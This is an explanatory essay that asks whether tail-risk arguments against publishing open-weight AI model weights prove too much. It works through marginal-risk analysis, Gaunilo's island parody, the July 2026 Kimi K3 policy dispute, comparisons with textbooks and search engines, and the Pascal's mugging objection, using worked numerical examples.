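# Do tail-risk arguments against open-weight AI prove too much?

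## Open weights, tail risk and what it means to prove too much

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Businesses, universities and public agencies build on such models because they cost little and no supplier can take them away. Some people argue that developers should not release the weights of the most powerful models, because even a small chance that someone uses one to kill a great many people outweighs the benefits of release. Critics answer that the same reasoning would also rule out textbooks, search engines and scientific journals. They allege that the argument "proves too much", the philosophical term for an argument whose reasoning would equally establish a conclusion that nearly everyone rejects.

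### What changes when weights are public

The weights of a language model are a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the finished list and enough computing hardware can run the model. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, the most of any open model at the time according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

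The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, so it can monitor traffic, refuse requests and cut customers off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

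*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) traces both the benefits and the risks of open weights to five properties. More people get access to the model. They can customise it more deeply, including by retraining it to remove its safeguards, and can run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot withdraw the model once it is released, and by default cannot see or moderate how people use it. The paper's definition of an open model includes those whose developers keep the code and training data private and attach licence terms, though malicious users can ignore those terms.

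Open and closed models differ less in practice than the definition suggests. Running a very large open model still takes expertise and money. Some developers let customers retrain closed models, which can damage their safeguards too. Companies that host open models could also do some of the monitoring that the original developer cannot.

The same five properties also produce the benefits of open weights. A hospital can run a model on patient records without sending the records to an outside firm. Researchers can study a model's internals and repeat an experiment years later, because no company can retire the model. No single developer decides for everyone what the model will refuse to do. Any argument for withholding a release has to count the loss of these benefits.

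### Marginal risk and uplift

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools, information and models already create. Uplift here means how much a model increases one person's ability to cause harm, compared with what that person could do without it. A model that recites facts about a pathogen found in any encyclopedia provides almost no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

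Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for judging marginal risk. The analyst first names the threat and the people likely to carry it out, then establishes how much of that risk exists without open models and which defences already address it. Next, the analyst gathers evidence of what open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

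They also applied the method to two cases. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, which they thought hard to defend against. The judgement on software flaws describes the models of early 2024, and later models are far more capable, so the method has lasted better than that verdict. They acknowledge that the method offers no way to trade marginal risk against marginal benefit, and that it leaves out "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody yet understands at all. Both gaps matter here because an argument about rare catastrophes has to weigh risk against benefit where evidence is scarcest.

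### The argument in steps

A tail risk is an unlikely outcome so harmful that it accounts for much of the expected harm. The tail-risk argument against publishing a model M is as follows.

1. Publishing the weights of M raises the probability of a mass-casualty catastrophe by some amount, Δp.
2. The harm of such a catastrophe, H, would be vast.
3. Expected harm is probability times harm, so publishing M adds an expected harm of Δp × H.
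4. That product is larger than B, the benefits of publishing M.
5. A developer should withhold any release whose added expected harm exceeds its benefits.
6. So the developer should withhold M.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a release adds a one in 100,000 chance of an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people. The added expected harm is then 100 deaths. If the added chance is one in 1,000, it is 10,000 deaths. The argument can hold even if the catastrophe is unlikely, as long as the added expected harm exceeds the benefits. To compare the two, somebody first has to put the benefits into comparable units.

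Step 1 is a claim about marginal risk because it concerns an increase in probability, Δp. Replacing Δp with the total probability of a pandemic would attribute to M deaths that withholding M could not prevent.

Rearranging the inequality shows the problem critics see. By this argument, a release is unjustified whenever Δp is greater than B/H. If the benefits are equivalent to 1,000 lives and the catastrophe would kill ten million people, an increase in its probability of more than one in 10,000 is enough to rule out the release. If the catastrophe would kill a billion, the threshold falls to one in a million, and nobody can measure a difference that small. The worse the imagined outcome, the less anyone needs to show about the model. It then becomes hard to explain why the same argument wouldn't rule out a good microbiology textbook, which also teaches a few dangerous people along with many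 harmless ones.

### Gaunilo's island

The classic example of an argument that proves too much is Anselm of Canterbury's eleventh-century argument for the existence of God. Anselm described God as the being than which nothing greater can be conceived. Even someone who denies that God exists understands this description, he reasoned, so such a being exists at least in that person's understanding. But existing in reality is greater than existing in the understanding alone. If the being existed only in the understanding, one could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the description. Anselm concluded that God exists in reality.

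Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, replied to Anselm with a parallel argument about an island more excellent than every other land, with riches and delicacies beyond counting. Anyone who understands this description has the island in their understanding. The island would be more excellent if it also existed in reality, so it must exist. Gaunilo wrote that if a man tried to convince him this way, he would either take it for a joke or wonder which of the two was the greater fool. The exchange survives in Gaunilo and Anselm's *In Behalf of the Fool*.

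Much of the technique's appeal is that Gaunilo did not have to find the broken step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* treats a successful parody as an adequate objection even when the critic can show neither a false premise nor an invalid inference. Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013) recommends the technique for disputes that might otherwise never end. However, a critic who doesn't look for the broken step can easily overlook a difference between the original argument and the parody.

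According to Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much*, a critic who says an argument proves too much may be alleging that a premise is false, that the premises give only inconclusive support, or that the argument's form is invalid. The six steps above are valid once step 5 is included, so the critic cannot fault their form. That leaves two objections, which call for different evidence. The critic can reject a premise, most plausibly the comparison in step 4 or the rule in step 5, or argue that nobody knows Δp well enough for the conclusion to have much support.

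A defender has three possible answers to any charge of this kind.

One way to answer the charge that an argument proves too much is to show a relevant difference between the cases. Anselm answered the lost-island objection this way, insisting that his reasoning worked only for the greatest conceivable being. Alvin Plantinga later proposed a specific difference: knowledge has a maximum, which is knowing everything, while one can always improve an island by adding palm trees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that past a certain point more palm trees just crowd the island. Any two cases differ in many ways, but a difference helps only if it bears on the step it is meant to save. Defenders of the tail-risk argument say that AI help has a scale and generality that no book has, and that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.

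One response is to **accept the supposedly absurd conclusion**. No one does this with the island. It is less outlandish with dangerous knowledge, since a defender can say that some publications ought to stay out of circulation and that the critic has found another example. How acceptable the conclusion is depends on how many publications the argument would restrict. Restricting a handful of laboratory protocols is tolerable, but restricting the contents of a university library would be much harder to accept.

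The defender can **narrow the premise** by rewriting step 5 to cover only increases in probability that some evidence supports, or only releases of models above a certain level of capability. The narrower rule needs a justification other than the wish to spare textbooks, or it is merely a list of exceptions. It may also no longer cover the release the defender set out to condemn.

Even if all three answers fail, the charge shows that an argument is faulty, not that its conclusion is false. Gaunilo, a monk, objected to the proof of God's existence but wrote that he understood God's existence "without any doubt". Similarly, if the comparison with textbooks defeats the six steps, publishing a particular model could still be a disastrous mistake, but someone would need a better argument to show it. A successful defence also settles little about any actual model, because the size of Δp and B remains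 as uncertain as before.

### Why the dispute came to a head in July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it performed nearly as well as the leading American closed models at a fraction of the price. Within days US officials were again weighing limits on Chinese open models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered several such measures the year before. These included putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues wary of regulation had blocked all of these measures, but some of them had since left.

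Fear of mass casualties played a minor part in this. The administration accused Moonshot of covert distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" for such theft. Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that the same officials defended open-weight development in general. British and American government evaluators found K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. That result weakens a possible tail-risk case against K3 based on cyberattacks, but it doesn't address biological risks.

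On 24 July, a group of technology companies published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The original version had 25 signatories. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 the same day. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft (2026), which hosts the letter, counted more than 270 a day later.

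The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of them on release and modified versions are hard to trace. They answered that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, that many outsiders examining a model find flaws sooner, and that people can breach or misuse closed models too. These arguments fit cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can patch it. The signatories wrote nothing about biological weapons, where the tail-risk argument is strongest. Some of them also stood to gain from open models. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider use of these models could raise chip sales for firms like Nvidia.

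Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's reply on 27 July, the same day that Moonshot put K3's full weights online, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that authoritarian governments would build the strongest AI, a danger he thought did not depend on whether anyone published the weights. His second concern was misuse for cyber or biological attacks. He thought open models might well carry more of that risk, but that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce it, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

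Amodei did dispute the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he suggested, a capable enough model might let someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He presented this, which covers steps 1 and 2 of the tail-risk argument, as a possibility to investigate. He did not go on to step 6, and instead asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

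David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. An unnamed source close to the administration also told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought officials a proposal to ban open-source models.

The public record suggests the opposite. OpenAI and Google, the other two big American sellers of closed models, signed the letter within days, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed a ban on Chinese open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House framework for reviewing new AI models, which officials settled in early August, did not cover open models. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight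 developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

Few people advocate banning all open-weight models. Serious defenders of the tail-risk argument use it only to oppose publishing particular, very capable models, so critics who say the argument proves too much have to show that this narrower version does.

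## The argument from textbooks, search engines and science

Most of the comparisons critics use today date from 2023, when governments were first considering rules for the most capable models. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper, proposed safety standards for developing such models, and possibly licences. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that a capable model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen. He argued that a general model that can't help with a crime is as impossible to build as a computer that can't email a blackmail threat. The only sure way to prevent misuse, on this view, is to keep people away from the model itself and offer them a narrow, supervised service.

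Howard wanted the law to treat models as it treats computers, pen and paper, punishing the person who does harm and usually leaving the toolmaker alone. Governments could also regulate risky uses, in medicine for example, and secure the places where misuse becomes physical. If benchtop DNA printers can make dangerous pathogens, securing them all would be a big job, but a smaller one than restricting the world's computers. His position rested on a view of history in which societies kept education and power to an elite for everyone's safety until the Enlightenment, when they took the risk of trusting people in general and the results proved them right. He thought licensing would bring back the older view, expressed by the philosopher Joseph de Maistre, that man is "too wicked to be free".

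Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later drafted much of the White House's AI Action Plan, applied similar reasoning to biological weapons in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2024. He argued that software is a form of knowledge. Schools choose which biology textbooks to assign, but anyone may write one and put it on the internet. He likened standards for the AI that hospitals buy to the schools' choice, and a rule that no model below some standard may exist to a ban on unapproved textbooks. Attackers would ignore such a rule, so to enforce it a government would have to remove genetic datasets, open models and programming tools from the internet, which Ball thought would take something like China's Great Firewall. This is a good objection to a general ban, but it has less force against the tail-risk argument, which concludes only that one developer should not publish one model.

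Others in the same debate chose more everyday comparisons. A would-be bioterrorist could get practical training and access to a laboratory by enrolling in an undergraduate microbiology course. Nobody blames semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, for the virology papers it turns up. Nobody proposes banning paper either, though it is useful for a weapons programme's lab notebooks.

The comparison with the printing press comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to run AI research at Meta. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reported that he made it at a Paris trade fair in June 2026, when discussing the US order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models are closed, so he was not talking about publishing weights. Faisal's *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*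 (2026) reported that he extended the comparison to open models in November. He accused Amodei of exaggerating their dangers to get them outlawed, and likened this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic. *Open 'AI' models are the future*, a post by a linguist at UC San Diego, makes a similar comparison between Anthropic and scribes who warn that literacy is too dangerous for the masses.

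Both comparisons assume that someone wants to ban open models in general. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, had already denied wanting this and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on particular books would be a closer historical parallel to his view. Suggesting a selfish motive also does little to settle the matter, since a company with a commercial interest can still be right about a danger.

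### Three claims in one comparison

Someone who says that a model is "just a library" may mean one of three things. The first is the availability claim, that the information is already available, so publishing the model adds too little risk to worry about. The second is the parity argument, that anything that helps people think also helps some of them do harm, so a reason for withholding the model would equally be a reason for closing the library. Of the three, only this one is an objection that the tail-risk argument proves too much. The third is that people have raised alarms about the spread of knowledge many times and been wrong.

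Critics often claim both that an open model adds nothing to what an attacker can find with a search engine and that it adds a great deal for a cancer researcher. These claims are hard to reconcile without an explanation. One possibility is that researchers mostly lack answers, while attackers mostly lack materials and laboratory skill. But that claim about how people make weapons needs its own evidence.

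### Is the information already available?

Critics who reviewed the 2023 literature on AI and biological weapons proposed two tests for it. The first, the substitution test, requires evidence that a model provides something people cannot get almost as easily from the internet, a textbook or a video. Stopping a model from explaining gunpowder is pointless when an encyclopedia explains it too. The second test concerns what holds attackers back. Physics textbooks circulate freely because the hard part of building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, and biology may have similar obstacles.

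Much of the literature failed both tests. Ball complained that a prominent policy paper from the Center for the Governance of AI and others like it supported their claims about biological weapons by citing papers that also had no evidence. In one experiment that these papers often cited, students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic and got alarming answers, but no comparison group used a search engine. The hackathon with Meta's open Llama-2 model that provoked much of the 2023 debate also had no such group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) later made a similar complaint in the academic literature, calling for more precise accounts of how a model would lead to physical harm and for realistic experiments with proper controls.

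Physical obstacles limit Δp, the added probability of catastrophe, but don't bring it to zero. Critics sometimes overstate their effect by arguing that if missing knowledge is only 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove only 0.1% of the difficulty. This is a mistake because the chances of success at each stage of an attack multiply. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of working out what to do and, separately, a 1% chance of then managing to produce and release the agent. The chance of success is one in 1,000. If a model raises the 10% to 50%, the chance becomes one in 200, five times as high, although production is still much the harder part. Even with perfect knowledge, this attacker would succeed only one time in 100.

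Both sides can cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. It had ample resources and meant to kill thousands, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people because the cult failed to make the gas pure enough and had trouble dispersing it. Published chemistry wasn't enough for the cult to carry out its plan. But a patient expert might help with problems like these, and whether a model can give that help depends on the model.

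The availability claim can therefore stop being true. One of Ball's grounds in 2024 was that language models learn from internet text and so shouldn't be expected to produce new insights. That reasoning fits a model that mostly retrieves what it has read better than one that can reason over biological data and guide laboratory work. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists both abilities as potentially useful to people with minimal expertise who want to recreate a biological threat.

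Assessments of the risk changed quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in December 2024 a review by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and several AI companies found no immediate risk from current models, relying in part on a test by OpenAI. By April 2025 OpenAI had changed its mind and judged that its models were approaching a level at which they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks. In June Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, went further and argued that current models already increase the risk. A developer's opinion of its own models is no substitute for a controlled trial, but the critics had accepted OpenAI's opinion when it was reassuring.

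Defenders of the tail-risk argument had complained from the start that they were worried about future models, while critics kept refuting a claim about current ones. The critics replied, with some justification, that the papers cited future dangers to recommend laws for the present. But at least one supporter of open models conceded in 2023 that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was ultimately a losing argument, because AI was getting more useful for most things and weapons were unlikely to be an exception.

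Ball's emphasis changed too. After five months in the White House, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that misuse risks "do exist and are real", and he mocked the idea that liability deals with them, since nobody can usefully sue Al-Qaeda over a pandemic. This also counts against Howard's comparison with pen and paper, because the threat of a lawsuit or prison may deter a blackmailer but will hardly deter someone ready to kill millions. Ball still opposes most AI regulation, now mainly because early rules tend to lock in bad arrangements.

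### False alarms

Howard took his history of false alarms from the policy analysts Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro, who describe a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. They found the pattern in reactions to the printing press, the phonograph and the early film camera. The usual example within AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, when Amodei was its vice-president of research. OpenAI held back the full model because it feared people would use it to flood the internet with fake news.

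A Chinese news article, 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), retells the story to support LeCun. *New Scientist* called the fears exaggerated a day after the announcement. Researchers at Cornell later tested how credible the model's writing was. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version half the size, which OpenAI had already released, scored 6.72. There was therefore little point in holding back the largest version once the smaller one was out. But both scores are rather high for fake text, so they don't show that either version was harmless.

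A run of false alarms is reasonable evidence that people overestimate the danger of new media, but poor evidence about rare catastrophes. If 20 releases each carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, which is a high risk, there would still be about an 82% chance that none of them caused one. At one in 1,000 each, it would be 98%. People who believe in the tail risk and people who don't would therefore both expect no catastrophe so far. The harms people feared from earlier media such as the phonograph were also far smaller than the deaths of ten million people.

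The fears sometimes turn out to be right. Ball, who is not opposed to technology, told 80,000 Hours that hunter-gatherers seem to have been taller and better fed than the early farmers who replaced them. He acknowledged that historians dispute this, but he found it persuasive.

### The parity argument

The parity argument can hold even if models are useful and the history is not reassuring. Critics illustrate it best by imagining a world in which nobody invented internet search until 2020. Researchers in that world could give students a search engine and watch them find out which viruses might cause a pandemic and which DNA suppliers check their orders. The researchers could truthfully report that search makes dangerous knowledge easier to reach, but few people would conclude that publishing an index of the internet should be a crime.

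Search engines are a better example than textbooks. A new microbiology textbook adds almost no marginal risk because hundreds of others already cover the same material, so a tail-risk argument that counts only marginal risk would not justify restricting it. The critic needs an example that made a real difference when it arrived, such as the first good search engine, the expansion of universities or the publication of new science.

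1. Publishing the weights of a capable model helps people think and work in general, so it also helps the few who want to kill on a large scale.
2. Universities, search engines and scientific journals also help people in general, including those few.
3. The tail-risk argument treats that help, combined with the vast harm it might lead to, as enough reason to withhold the model.
4. No difference between the model and these institutions bears on that reasoning.
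5. So the same reasoning would be enough to withhold universities, search engines and journals.
6. Withholding them would be wrong.
7. So the reasoning is faulty.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and it becomes more secure as models improve. OpenAI, which sells closed models, writes that the "same underlying capabilities" drive biological progress and could help with weapons. Even if a developer left virology out of a model's training, the model would still help with planning, chemistry and everything else an attacker has to learn.

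The premise about universities also holds. A microbiology degree teaches practical skills that no text can fully convey, and the department provides the equipment. Teachers may notice a student who behaves strangely, but the degree is just as useful to an attacker who graduates. If that supervision matters, it is an objection to the fourth premise, that the cases don't differ in a relevant way.

A careful defender should object to the third premise. The full tail-risk argument requires weighing the added expected harm, Δp × H, against the benefits, B. Suppose, again with invented figures, that universities do as much good each year as saving a million lives. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the argument counts against universities only if they raise its yearly probability by more than 10 percentage points. If it would kill a billion, the threshold is 0.1 percentage points,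 and one would still need a reason to think universities exceed it. So a defender who estimates the benefits honestly is not committed to closing universities. The premise is true of a looser version of the argument, in which someone says that a model might help a terrorist cause a pandemic but does not weigh that risk against the benefits. The critics are right about this version, which is common in public debate.

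The careful defender who counts graduates' discoveries among the benefits of universities must also count users' discoveries among the benefits of open models. Critics in 2023 pointed out that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and argued that if open models led to earlier cures for several cancers, that might outweigh even a hundred such attacks. Anthrax is too mild an example, because it does not spread from person to person and the feared catastrophe does. But the critics were right to complain that papers recommending restrictions barely looked at what those restrictions would sacrifice.

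Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Comparisons with pens and printing presses cannot prove that no relevant difference exists. Critics can only use them to challenge defenders to name one, and defenders have named several, involving the reach of AI help and the impossibility of recalling a model. A difference matters only if it changes the size of Δp, H or B.

Sometimes a defender can meet the challenge without pointing to any difference at all. Some researchers proposed in 2023 that developers who publish weights should be strictly liable for catastrophes and carry insurance against them. A critic asked whether the authors of books should have to do the same. A defender could say yes. Insurers would presumably charge next to nothing to cover a microbiology textbook, so the rule would leave textbooks alone without making an exception for them. (Another participant feared that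 insured authors would attract lawsuits whether or not they were at fault.)

The sixth premise is secure for universities and libraries as a whole, but less so for each thing they publish. One participant thought it had been a mistake to publish so much research openly, because a model could put together dangerous pieces scattered across thousands of papers that nobody has time to read. Someone who thinks this will regret that some papers were published, but need not regret that journals exist.

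A trial showing that an open model doubles a novice's chance of producing a dangerous virus would refute the availability claim but not the parity argument, since a microbiology degree presumably raises that chance far more and universities still award them. Proof that a model helps attackers, even a great deal, therefore doesn't answer the parity argument.

### Does AI help harmful work more than useful work?

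Some critics have said they would be persuaded by evidence that AI is relatively more useful for making biological weapons than for doing things in general.

This relative test is better than asking whether a model helps at all. Even electric lighting and paper help a weapons laboratory, so everything would fail that test. The relative test can separate a general education from a step-by-step protocol for making a pathogen, which helps with harm and little else. Researchers could also collect the evidence it requires, by giving people a harmless stand-in for weapons work and an ordinary scientific task, with and without the model, and comparing the gains.

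A little algebra shows why the test makes sense. Let U be the yearly value, measured in lives, of the useful work that a technology assists, and let p be the yearly probability of a catastrophe that would kill H people. Suppose the technology multiplies the useful work by g and the probability of catastrophe by h. It then adds (g − 1)U in benefits and (h − 1)pH in expected deaths. If it helps both equally, so that g = h = k, the net gain is (k − 1)(U − pH), which is positive whenever the useful work is worth more than the expected toll of catastrophes. This is surely true of human work as a whole, which is roughly why mass education has been a good thing even though some of the people it educates become murderers.

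But in deciding whether to publish a set of weights, U should include only the work that depends on having them, since many researchers could get most of the same help from a closed model. An attacker whom a closed service would refuse or report may depend entirely on the weights. Suppose the work that needs open weights saves 1,000 lives a year, and the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people is one in 5,000, or 2,000 expected deaths. A model that increases both by 10% would save 100 more lives a year and cause 200 more expected deaths, so publishing it would be a mistake even though it helps useful and harmful work in equal proportion.

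The test can also go wrong in the other direction. If the useful work saves 100,000 lives a year, improving it by 10% saves another 10,000. A model that did this while doubling the chance of the attack would add 2,000 expected deaths. It would fail the relative test badly, yet on these figures publishing it would do much more good than harm.

Measurement is also harder than it looks, because the same improvement at each stage can help a long project much more than a short one. A project with ten stages, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising each stage to 60% makes it succeed about once in 165, a sixfold improvement, while a single-stage job improves by only a fifth. This doesn't favour one side in general, since making a weapon and making a vaccine both take many stages. But a trial of short tasks could find equal help where the real-world results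 would be very unequal.

In the 2023 debate, one reply to the critics' demand was that weapons work should be compared with defence, not with useful work in general. On this view, a class of models that helps attackers more than defenders is dangerous, however useful it is for other work. Ball was hopeful about defence, and asked readers to imagine what the best scientific institutions could do in a world where poorly trained people could make new weapons. But a vaccine takes time to test, manufacture and distribute, and the virus spreads in the meantime.

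Comparing attack with defence gives a better estimate of how far a release changes the probability of catastrophe, but it leaves out cancer treatments and all other benefits unrelated to defence, which still have to be counted in U. Even a perfect trial would measure only the multipliers g and h, so p, H and U would remain matters of judgement.

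## The objection that the argument is a Pascal's mugging

Some critics of the tail-risk argument reject step 5, the rule that a developer should withhold any release whose added expected harm exceeds its benefits. They call this reasoning a Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an obvious liar promises an enormous payoff in exchange for a wallet. Anyone who maximises expected value has to hand it over, because there is a vanishingly small chance that the promise is true. The critics argue that if step 5 would require a sensible person to do the same, it proves too much.

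### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in 2007, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops the mathematician Blaise Pascal and offers him a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will bring him double the money tomorrow, or even ten times as much. Pascal refuses. When the mugger asks him how likely it is that the promise will be kept, Pascal guesses one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents, which looks like a good bet at those odds.

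Pascal still refuses, and his reason is sound. The wallet holds 10 livres. The mugger might possibly come back with 100 livres, but he is much less likely to come back with 20,000.

The mugger then offers days of happy life instead of money. Pascal admits that he maximises expected utility, which he measures in such days, and that he thinks 2,000 of them exactly twice as good as 1,000. The mugger claims to have magical powers that can provide any finite number. Pascal gives a one in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true and that the mugger would keep any promise, however extravagant. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected return of 100 happy days in exchange for one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

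The mugger's trick works easily on Pascal because he assigns the same probability to every promise, however large. But it can also work on someone who grows more suspicious as the promises grow. Suppose, for illustration, that each time the mugger promises a hundred times as much, Pascal thinks the promise is a tenth as likely to be kept. The expected payoff still grows tenfold each time.

| Happy days promised | Chance that the mugger delivers | Expected happy days |
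|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

Giving up the wallet would mean losing one happy day, so he breaks even on the second offer and should accept the third. If he had become a hundred times more sceptical with each offer, the expected return would have stayed at a tenth of a day, and no promise could have persuaded him. Raising the payoff can decide the choice only when the payoff grows faster than its probability shrinks.

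In the tail-risk argument, the harm of the catastrophe, H, takes the place of the mugger's promise. If H counts only people alive today, it cannot exceed about eight billion deaths, so nobody can keep raising it. Even at that maximum, a release with benefits worth 1,000 lives would be unjustified only if it raised the probability of catastrophe by more than one in eight million, which is a very low but fixed threshold.

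Some people also count everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. If there would have been 10 quadrillion such people (another invented figure), the threshold falls to one in ten trillion. Nobody could show that a microbiology textbook stays below that, let alone an AI model, and even buying a drink might exceed it. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the minuscule chance that an everyday action affects humanity's long-term future. The comparison with a mugging is therefore fair when a defender's case depends on counting the unborn, but much less obviously fair when the feared outcome is a pandemic that kills ten million people.

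### Too small, or without a basis?

People who call an argument a Pascal's mugging may mean that the probability is too small to act on even if it is correct, or that nobody has a good reason to believe the figure, whatever its size. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* draws a similar distinction using roulette. At a well-run casino, the chance that the ball lands on 12 is one in 38. At an unfamiliar casino that may have rigged its wheel, a gambler has to guess the chance, and that guess partly reflects the gambler's ignorance.

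Calling an argument a Pascal's mugging can mean that its probability is too small or that the probability lacks evidence. Bostrom's mugger is open to both complaints, so comparing a real argument to his doesn't make clear which one is meant. The complaints can apply separately. A lottery with a known one-in-a-trillion chance of winning is open only to the first, while a confident forecast, made without evidence, that aliens will probably land within ten years is open only to the second. So a defender who shows that a probability is large has not yet shown that it is well founded.

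### Are the probabilities too small?

The blogger Ozy Brennan answers the complaint that the probability is tiny in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Brennan asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. None of them said the chance was one in a sextillion but worth worrying about because so many future people were at stake. Brennan thinks their figures are too high and would guess perhaps 1%, which is still an ordinary probability, about the chance that someone has red hair.

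Brennan also rejects real Pascalian reasoning. Someone who took one-in-a-sextillion chances seriously would also have to consider that making a stranger late home from work might change which child the stranger conceives, and so bring a saviour of humanity into the world. There are endless possibilities like this, and nobody can tell which are more likely.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats the danger as pure fantasy, but the objection is about the chance that the decision changes the outcome, and a high baseline risk is little evidence of that. Defenders of AI safety work have made this point themselves with a variation on the mugger's story. Suppose that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the stranger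 is still a mugger, because handing over the wallet will almost certainly make no difference.

For a single release, that chance is the Δp of step 1, the probability of catastrophe with the release minus the probability without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineered pandemic killing ten million people has a 2% chance of happening in the next five years if the developer withholds a model and a 2.1% chance if it publishes the model. Multiplying the deaths by 2.1% gives 210,000 expected deaths, but the release adds only 10,000 of them, because it raises the probability by 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000.

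Now suppose that a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months whatever this developer does, and that the added risk is spread evenly over the five years. Withholding the model then avoids only the first six months of added risk, or a tenth of the total. The difference falls to one in 10,000, and the added expected deaths fall to 1,000. If the rival is only 80% likely to publish, the added expected deaths are 2,800, because there is a 20% chance that withholding would prevent all 10,000 expected deaths.

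Supporters of open models often argue that someone else will soon publish an equivalent model anyway. This reduces both the risks and the benefits that depend on this developer's decision. If the model would save 5,000 lives, also spread evenly over the five years, and the rival is certain to publish, then only 500 of those lives depend on this developer. The comparison changes from 10,000 deaths against 5,000 lives saved to 1,000 against 500, so publishing is still a mistake, though a smaller one.

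The balance changes only if those six months are unusual. They would be more dangerous than average if DNA suppliers were still tightening their checks on orders, and more valuable if researchers urgently needed the model during an outbreak. The developer's choice may also influence the rival's. If withholding the model led the rival to hold back too, it would prevent much more than six months of risk.

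Even a probability of one in 10,000 is far higher than the mugger's odds. Jet engines fail roughly once every 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes caused by engine failure are rarer than one in a million flights, but airlines still train pilots to land on the remaining engine, and few people would call that giving in to a Pascal's mugging. The objection that the probability is too small is therefore weak against any release that plausibly adds a risk of one in 10,000, or even one in a million. However, airlines can base their figures on millions of flights, and their precautions don't deprive anybody of a useful technology.

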